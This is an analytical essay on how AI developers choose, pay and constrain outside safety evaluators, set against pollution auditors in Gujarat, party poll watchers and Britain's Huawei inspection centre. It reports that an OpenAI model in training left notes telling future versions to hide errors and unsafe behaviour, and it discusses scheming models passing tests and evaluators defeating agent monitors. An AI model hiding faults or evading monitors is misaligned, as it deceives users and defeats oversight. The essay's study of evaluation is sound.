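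Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. OpenAI has long argued that outside testers protect it against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a company's own staff to find what they expect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also says the access lets assessors find failures its own researchers did not anticipate. Both arguments are reasonable. Nobody outside the companies has ever had routine access to the training records of unreleased models, and a narrow contract at least lets both sides learn which requests cause trouble. The risk is that the pilot's terms become the norm, since no law obliges either company to offer better ones.

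### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI chose every evaluator in the table. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank has no say in who they are. At the other extreme, Huawei itself employed the inspectors at the British centre that checked its equipment. METR's team at Anthropic falls between the two, since METR employs the team but Anthropic invited it.

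The companies have few evaluators to choose from. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent verifiers, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the people in it know each other. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses critical systems, doubts that such ties can be avoided, because people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

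Evaluators manage these ties mainly by disclosing them and by keeping some people off particular evaluations. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it reports any conflicts it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers correct for bias, as Calvert's argument requires, though they would find it hard to judge how much to correct for a shared office.

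METR has weaker financial ties to AI companies than Accenture does. Donations fund METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It accepts no compensation from AI companies for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This seems to conflict with *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), which reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

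The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth $400,000. This is a standing practice, and METR lists five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that have provided access and tokens (the units of text AI companies bill for). So donors paid for the staff, and OpenAI covered the computing cost of an inquiry into its own agents.

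METR could have afforded the bill, which was slightly over 0.5 per cent of the money it had just raised. It is more awkward that the investigators used a model from the same family as the agents under investigation. OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the AI system they used.

### Access and the next contract

METR has acknowledged in writing the kind of pressure that Saurous described. Its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Donations would not remove this incentive, because only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

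Either company can drop an evaluator without breaking a contract. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so OpenAI need only decline to continue. The companies also offer the possibility of further work or access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access, and METR's wider study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on its scope. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while its own future terms depend on Anthropic.

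Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

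That is probably too strong in METR's case. A developer that wants to be believed needs an evaluator whom outsiders already trust, and METR can turn work down. This may be why METR obtained employee-like access and the right to publish at Anthropic, while organisations with less of a record there did not.

The developers, for their part, fear that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. METR now has assignments at both companies. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the measures under discussion in early October included having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. On 14 October, METR asked instead for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

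METR (2026) describes the rules it uses to address fears of leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename. Its team at Anthropic is closed off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect the host, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can challenge the team's judgement. They are also imperfect. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

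### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

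Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Much of the story still holds. Anthropic confirmed that it approves some reports, and Reuters saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

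A redaction can have much the same effect as a veto if it removes the evidence for a conclusion. On 5 November, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, based on about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was much of the reason. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

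Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and show other developers how to go faster. This is the transparency-security trade-off within a single industry. The argument is serious, but a company with something to hide could also make it, so METR's right to contest redactions in public matters.

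Evaluators also edit themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident together. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. Both organisations stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that, when drafting, editing and redacting, they took account of the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator with no personal interest could make the same choice to protect later inspections, which is the difficulty with Kydd's peace-minded mediator.

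### The dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

All three have criticised the terms that OpenAI announced in November, which in their view make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that the week he left, he saw external auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. The researchers have an obvious grievance against their former employer, but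 their description of the terms largely matches what Apollo and OpenAI have published.

The dismissals, justified or not, may limit what an evaluator can learn. Much of an embedded evaluator's advantage over an outside monitor comes from talking to people who know where to look. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders has reason to say only what is plainly permitted. OpenAI's attestation rule adds to that caution, because the company decides whether a conversation can be published without independent proof. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, one of which is protection from retaliation.

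### What an embedded evaluator can find out about a training run

Embedded evaluators are best placed to discover what a declared run taught the model. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to rule out scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, because a model that has learned to hide its behaviour may pass every test. Apollo wants outsiders to assess training runs by examining checkpoints from different stages, rollouts, the data and tasks used in training, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Reward signals can show that training rewarded misbehaviour, and an early checkpoint may openly show behaviour that the final model hides.

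OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo could find similar cases that OpenAI missed or judged too leniently. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute such a claim, but searching selected data cannot fully establish it.

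METR's assignment at OpenAI covers the largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. Selecting the run by size gives OpenAI less influence over what METR examines than letting OpenAI choose the run would. But METR cannot confirm that this run is the largest without knowing about the others, and it has no mandate to examine smaller runs.

None of the announced assignments is to determine whether a training run has stayed under a legal limit. An evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could probably make a fair attempt because, unlike a chip maker or a cloud company, it can look at the developer's computing from the inside, across all of its suppliers. For most language models, the number of operations in pre-training is roughly six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens in the data. An evaluator without access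 to the architecture may not know how many weights are in use, and would then have to work from chip-hours instead.

A hidden run would be even harder to detect. Evaluators see only the systems that the company shows them, and for many claims they have to assume that it answers in good faith. The Hugging Face inquiry shows that a company's first answer can be incomplete. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data, though they praised the access it eventually gave. A developer that wanted to conceal a run would try to avoid such gaps. Finding the run would require methods that do not depend on the developer, such as power readings and chip counts, or an employee willing to talk.

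### Findings the companies would not have chosen

METR has published several unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought offered little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a researcher from Redwood, revealed more.

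By Calvert's argument, these findings are stronger evidence than the same criticism from a rival would be, because METR has reasons to stay on good terms with both companies. Readers know less about what METR's public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* omits, because the companies approved which nonpublic information it could disclose. METR wrote a private report for each participating company before writing the public one.

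None of these findings concerns a company breaking a rule on the size or conduct of a training run. They also came from reviews that METR began before the new arrangements, and McCandlish stressed that the November report was separate from the embedded team's work. By then, METR had published nothing from the embedded team and OpenAI had not signed its four agreements, so nobody has yet seen how either company responds to unfavorable findings from an embedded evaluator.

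### Legal remedies

Kokotajlo thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluations, with rules on how extensive they should be, would change the balance of power. No such requirement was in force at the time of NPR's report in autumn 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators, and Illinois's yearly audits do not begin until 2028.

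California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent organisations that can test the most capable AI models by 1 January 2028. Certification would help the public recognise a competent evaluator, but, like California's auditor rules, it would not stop a developer from choosing the friendliest one. California's state panel has proposed that officials assign auditors, which would address this problem. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed it by assigning auditors to factories at random and paying them from a common pool.

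House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the accord that a little oversight, including external auditing, would be appropriate. Mowshowitz expected Congress to attempt another moratorium on state AI laws before the end of the year, which could undercut California's approach.

The courts offer another route. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the event and may take years, but it lets the state demand documents and sworn testimony from people OpenAI did not select, which no embedded evaluator can do.

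## Factory auditors and party poll watchers

It is too early to measure how much an AI company's choice of evaluator affects the findings, but there is better evidence from older kinds of monitoring. Economists have compared auditors hired by the factories they inspected with auditors who were not, and political scientists have compared polling places where a party had its own watchers with similar ones where it had none.

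### Factories that chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

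The safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480 at the time) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported. Auditors, plants and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality.

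Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's cooperation. They studied all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the existing one.

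In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, sampling the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

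The colleges' readings served as the measure of true emissions. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants that still chose their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the regulator. A final survey, about six months after the last audits, measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter in smoke, and 73 per cent of their readings lay in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent of plants over the limit. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Even if all 7 plants in 100 that the auditors reported as over the limit really were, so were 52 of the 93 with clean reports, or 56 per cent. A regulator who ignored the reports would have put the chance that a plant was over the limit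 at 59 per cent. When the bias is this strong, Calvert's reader learns little from a clean report, even after correcting for the bias.

Across all eight pollutants, the readings taken near the end of the second year compare as follows.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
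| Overstatement by the auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of real breaches that auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The bottom row counts every breach the auditors reported as real, so it is an upper limit on what they caught. The gap in that row is close to the one between the imaginary sympathetic and neutral monitors in the earlier example, which reported 20 and 80 per cent of breaches.

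Auditors making numbers up is a simpler explanation for the old system's overstatement than plants preparing for audits, and the price of an audit supports it. Plants may have caused some of the overstatement, because they knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters that day, whereas the colleges came without notice. But plants in both groups had this warning, and the overstatement nearly vanished in one group. A day of careful filtering also would not explain why so many readings landed just under the limit.

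Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with readings in the final survey averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other group (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

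The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 points, which could also be chance. Honest auditing made a credible report more likely for every plant, but the improvement came from plants far above the limit, because only they had much to fear from such a report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

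A companion experiment in Gujarat had the regulator itself inspect plants more often. According to the research grant's record on Grantome, this improved compliance modestly and at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many extra plants to get a few to clean up.

### Which part of the reform mattered

Each plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much assignment, central payment or spot checks would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work in isolation. A flat fee is little use if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and spot checks are weak if lenient auditors get more business. Without any checking, auditors would probably have kept the higher pay without doing better audits.

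Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked in both groups at once. These firms reported more breaches at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms or by making auditors too well off to cheat. The evidence is weaker when the comparison uses only the readings that the colleges repeated. The estimated gain in accuracy is then about a quarter smaller, and if the reform had no effect, there would be roughly a 12 per cent chance of seeing a gain that large by luck.

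The evidence is weaker for two of the parts, pay for accuracy and surprise checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but anything else that changed there at the same time could also have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently had a surprise check at a plant under the old system later reported more accurately at plants under that system, which suggests that the risk of a check matters.

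The best auditors were paid only 17,500 rupees, or about $350, more per audit than the worst, and a plant facing closure could presumably have offered more. In Tirole's model of collusion, a reward smaller than the bribe should fail. The spot checks probably made up some of the difference by making invented readings hard to get away with for long. If each visit carried an independent 20 per cent risk of a check, an auditor who visited five plants three times each would have had about a 3.5 per cent chance of avoiding a check all year.

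Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings diverged more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, which suggests that who pays can by itself affect a rating. But the market does not always reward leniency. Even under Gujarat's old system, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat more, so at least some plants wanted a report that others would believe.

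Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the reform in 2015, when it issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors. This is reported in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, adds that the new scheme cited the findings. Both organisations have an interest in showing that their research has influence, but the regulator's scheme is a public document. India's environment ministry later adopted random assignment for a national system of auditors, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains.

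The way auditors are paid has been harder to change. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system still needs repeat audits by regulators and a pooled fund to pay auditors, so that companies do not pay them directly. A country that assigns auditors at random but lets companies pay them would be using one part of a package whose parts nobody has shown to work separately. Duflo and colleagues warn that even the full package might weaken after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

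### Party agents at polling stations

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who were supposed to be independent, party representatives are at polling stations because they are partisan. Each wants their own party to win, and the system relies on them to watch the other parties.

Argentina's 2011 national elections show what party poll watchers do when some parties have more of them than others. Officials picked a citizen at random from the municipality to run each voting table, and each party could send an observer. Observers could object to the handling of a vote but could not count votes. They also had to keep their party's ballot papers in stock. Each party printed its own, and voters went alone into a classroom, chose a paper and sealed it in an envelope. A voter or a rival's observer could therefore steal a party's papers, and if that party had no observer there to replace them, its supporters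 had no ballot paper to use.

Simply comparing tables with and without an observer would be misleading, because parties find volunteers most easily where they are popular. *Who monitors the monitor?* (Casas, Diaz and Trindade, 2017) instead compares tables within the same school, where voters are assigned to tables by surname and so should have much the same politics. The working version (Casas and colleagues, 2015) describes the data, which cover 31,350 tables in 4,166 schools across Buenos Aires province and include the party affiliation that observers wrote beside their signatures on the count forms.

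In the raw figures, a party's vote is about 20 per cent higher where it has an observer. Within the same school, the difference falls to 1.2 per cent in the working version. The published estimate is 1.5 per cent on average and up to 6 per cent for some parties. These are percentages of the party's own votes, so a party with 15 per cent support at an average table of about 280 voters would gain less than one vote on average.

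The method depends on surnames being unrelated to politics. Casas and colleagues tested this on more than 1,500 candidates for the lower house and found no link between the five most common initials and any party. Parties also could not easily have picked favourable tables in advance, because 2011 was the first presidential election in which men and women voted at the same tables. However, about a third of observers signed without giving a party, and Casas and colleagues had to assume that these omissions were random.

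Whether the extra votes count as cheating depends on what happened at the tables without an observer. Turnout was no higher where a party had an observer, which is evidence against ballot stuffing or paying people to turn up. The effects were also no larger in poor or thinly populated districts, where vote buying is usually easiest. The pattern fits missing ballot papers better, and these made up 73 per cent of complaints on one monitoring group's website in 2013. If this explanation is right, observers mostly protect votes that their party would otherwise lose, and the count is more accurate at tables with an observer.

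There is also indirect evidence of cheating. Blank votes were about 3 per cent higher at tables with an observer from the ruling party of President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, as one would expect if some of those observers were removing other parties' papers, though nobody recorded who removed them. The extra votes for observers' parties also came mainly from municipalities with less civic capital, the habit of making personal sacrifices for the common good. The researchers measured this by how many residents had registered as organ donors. Where more people had registered, observers made no difference. Casas and colleagues take this as a further hint that the influence was illegitimate, although it could equally mean that there was less theft to guard against in those places.

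Ascencio and Rueda (2019), in *Partisan Poll Watchers and Electoral Manipulation*, studied Chamber of Deputies elections in Mexico, where electoral irregularities are common. They found that a party's vote share is higher where its representatives are present, and argue that the representatives cause at least some of the difference. To find out why parties send representatives, they built a model in which each party decides how many to send to a precinct while anticipating its rivals' decisions, and estimated it from the data.

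Parties sent representatives where they expected their opponents to send theirs. A party that mainly wanted to cheat would have more reason to choose places where nobody was watching, so Ascencio and Rueda conclude that representatives play a primarily protective role, even though they are often involved in irregularities themselves. This conclusion depends on how well the model separates a response to rivals from other reasons two parties might both care about the same precinct. The Argentine design needs fewer assumptions about the parties but provides less evidence about their motives.

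### When rivals watch the same table

A party gains most from an observer when no rival has one. For the Popular Front, a party led by the former president Eduardo Duhalde, an observer added about 1.9 per cent to the party's votes when other parties also had observers, and 6.7 per cent when none did. Missing ballot papers cannot easily explain the difference, since a party's observer can replace them whether or not others are watching. Casas and colleagues see this as fairly clear evidence of illegitimate influence, and they recommend either equal numbers of partisan observers or only unbiased ones. They also quote a remark credited to Rafael Pascual, a leader of the Radical party, that it was his "moral duty" to commit fraud if the opposition sent no monitors.

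Equal numbers of party observers are hard to achieve. The average polling table in Buenos Aires province had 2.7 observers for seven parties. The ruling party had one at 90 per cent of tables, while a small workers' party had one at 1.7 per cent. Opposing advocates face the same problem when one side has better access to the evidence.

Paraguay goes further than Argentina by letting party representatives staff the polling booths. *Getting a seat at the table* (Duarte and Carrizosa, 2025) also uses the near-random assignment of voters to booths, in the 2018 general elections. There too, the established parties differed in their ability to send people everywhere. A partisan poll worker cut an opposing party's share of the vote by up to 1.1 percentage points. That is enough to decide a close race, even though the parties are supposed to keep the system fair by checking each other.

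People also seem to trust a pair of rivals more than a single partisan. In survey experiments with national samples of Americans, respondents generally rated an election as fairer when it had watchers from both parties or watchers employed by the state, especially if the watchers wore badges (Cohen and Sheagley 2024, *Partisan Poll Watchers and Americans' Perceptions of Electoral Fairness*). Respondents were judging descriptions, so the experiments measure confidence, not accuracy. Confidence also matters for a treaty on AI, because governments on both sides have to accept the result.

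### Applying this to a training run

The engineering colleges could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, because its emissions usually change little from one week to the next. Election officials can recount ballots, and the researchers in Argentina could compare each table with its neighbours. A training run happens only once, so someone who doubts an evaluator's report cannot repeat the measurements and has to rely on logs, checkpoints and saved data that the developer holds. There is no independent record of power use or network traffic unless somebody metered them during the run.

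A spot check on a training run therefore has to be arranged before the run begins. The closest equivalent to the colleges' visits is rerunning randomly chosen jobs in compute accounting. The Gujarat result is encouraging, since auditors became much more honest although the colleges repeated only a fifth of their readings. But reruns cannot catch undeclared work, and a monitor of AI training may have nothing like the regulator's list of plants or Argentina's list of voting tables.

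Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked for plants in the experiment in its first year and 34 in the second. Only some of the few dozen organisations that evaluate AI models could assess a frontier training run, and they serve a handful of developers. A lottery would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator, but evaluators would still worry about access to the next model unless an official guaranteed it. Developers, who already fear leaks, would probably resist a lottery.

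Frequent rotation would also give auditors less time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning takes a long time, assignments of more than a year may work better. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluation, where evaluators have to learn a company's internal systems before they can ask good questions, but the extra time would also let evaluators grow closer to their hosts.

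Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with their reports. An official could reward an evaluator whose count of a run's operations matched a second team's count. A judgement about whether a model would try to deceive its developer is much harder to score, because two careful teams may disagree and neither can be proved right at the time. Assigning evaluators and paying them centrally would still help with such judgements by removing some of the reasons to lean one way, but the Gujarat evidence comes from auditors who also faced spot checks.

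Finally, the dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity and had done so often enough to make the threat credible. About one plant in ten had lost its utilities in the year before the experiment. Even so, roughly 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit report, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. AI companies that have promised the White House to hire auditors face no comparable penalty for a bad audit report or a missing one.

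## Inspectors employed by the company they inspect

The audit firms in Gujarat depended on the factories for business, but the auditors were not factory employees. Some governments have gone further and relied on inspectors employed by the company they inspected, because hardly anyone else had the skill and access to examine its products. Britain did this with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the United States with Boeing's airliners.

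### The centre at Banbury

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract for Huawei equipment. Intelligence officials later warned that the Chinese state might exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid all the centre's costs, and Huawei employees there looked for security flaws in the products it sold to British operators.

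Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this "self-policing" in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee had assumed, until it asked, that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran the centre. GCHQ defended the arrangement, noting that the director was a former GCHQ deputy director who controlled the centre's budget, and that no Chinese manager had a say in the technical staff's pay or promotion. As employees, the inspectors could also use Huawei's internal database of defects, which the company almost never opened to outsiders. The committee still recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. Even as employees, the inspectors did not get the code they needed for full assessments until Huawei began to release it in March 2012.

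The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, then reviewed the centre, and the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) summarises his conclusions. He conceded that the employment arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but kept it, partly because Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers that would complicate access for anyone else. To reduce Huawei's influence over the staff, he decided that GCHQ would chair the panel that chose the centre's senior managers and that a new board would oversee the centre's work.

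The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the Oversight Board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government departments and from operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in disputes. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes these terms and the rules for staff. Every inspector needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. Three recruits failed to get clearance in 2017 and had to leave.

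The government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The firm found no major concerns, but the board had told it not to judge whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. The centre's independence also depended partly on Huawei's cooperation. Its managing director ran its finances and hiring under a letter of authority from the company. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, the letter expired in December 2020 and Huawei was late in replacing it. In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

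### What the inspectors found

In July 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had the risks from Huawei's equipment under control. Its *Annual Report 2019* described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In the software of a 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six copies but still contained code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also redefined some safe functions to call unsafe ones, which made the code look compliant when it was not.

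Officials found some of the problems themselves. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components. The NCSC then tested the process by having Huawei's engineers search the live development database for OpenSSL. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions. The test was informative because the officials, rather than Huawei, chose what to look up.

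From 2012 the centre also reported each problem outside the company, telling the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time as Huawei's headquarters, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might get the full details later than the others, as happened in 2019. A manager at Huawei could therefore dispute a finding but not easily suppress it. In 2016 Huawei rejected a report from the centre on the company's disorderly software management. The inspectors and the NCSC kept investigating, and by 2019 the board was satisfied that the problems were real and ran across the company's products.

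The board, which included Huawei executives, agreed its reports unanimously. By Calvert's argument, this makes their criticism of Huawei more convincing than the same criticism from an American rival. Their reassurances deserve more caution, because the NCSC had designed the arrangement and had a stake in its success. It described the discovery of defects as "an indication of the model working properly". That is a fair reading, but an agency that treats every discovery of a defect as a success is unlikely to conclude that its model has failed.

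The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. But the inspectors could not rule out a deliberate flaw because, as GCHQ had told Parliament, nobody could search over a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. Careless code also makes sabotage harder to detect, since a planted weakness looks like another mistake.

Credible reports did not quickly change Huawei's conduct. In 2010 British officials first demanded that Huawei manage its software versions properly, and in 2018 they still found its management inconsistent. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, which the board called a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". By the end of 2020 the company had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products. The government did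 not order operators to remove installed equipment until 2020.

### Matching the code inspected to the code in use

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. Other programs convert it into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. The centre inspected source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. Unless Huawei had built those binaries from the inspected code, a clean inspection proved little about the networks.

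The natural test is to rebuild the product from the inspected source code and compare the result with Huawei's binary. Engineers call a successful match "binary equivalence" because small, harmless differences are acceptable. The test failed because Huawei's build process was not repeatable. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source code. Huawei had also been sending the centre only a subset of its code. When it delivered the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than before. The board did not accuse the company of deliberately omitting anything.

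By mid-2018 the engineers could rebuild one product reliably, but no operator could install that version. By the end of 2019, nine years after the centre opened, its staff had verified matches for eight builds. Each had been a special project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain the effort. A match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, which may still be bad.

Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem, and researchers are working on cryptographic proof of which model is running. The equivalent of rebuilding the product would be repeating the whole training run, which would cost about as much as the original. Even an honest repeat may not match exactly, because of small variations in how chips carry out arithmetic. In compute accounting, verifiers therefore rerun only samples of the training.

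### Why Britain removed Huawei

In January 2020, ten months after the board reported serious and systematic defects, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 per cent of Britain's 5G access networks, which connect phones to masts, but barred it from the most sensitive parts of the 5G networks. Ministers therefore had the centre's findings when they judged the risk manageable.

In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer obtain chips of its own design from manufacturers that used American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts or untested tools. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending equipment and designs to Banbury, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company. Employing the inspectors through Huawei was supposed to secure their access, but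 it now put that access at risk. That November, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that Huawei still owned indirectly.

On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* presents this as a response to the sanctions. The centre's findings were a secondary factor. The NCSC cited Huawei's poor software engineering record as a reason to doubt that it could redesign its products safely, and expected the known quality problems to get worse. The oversight board had no input into the decision. This is the official account, and ministers were also under pressure from Washington and their own party to exclude the company.

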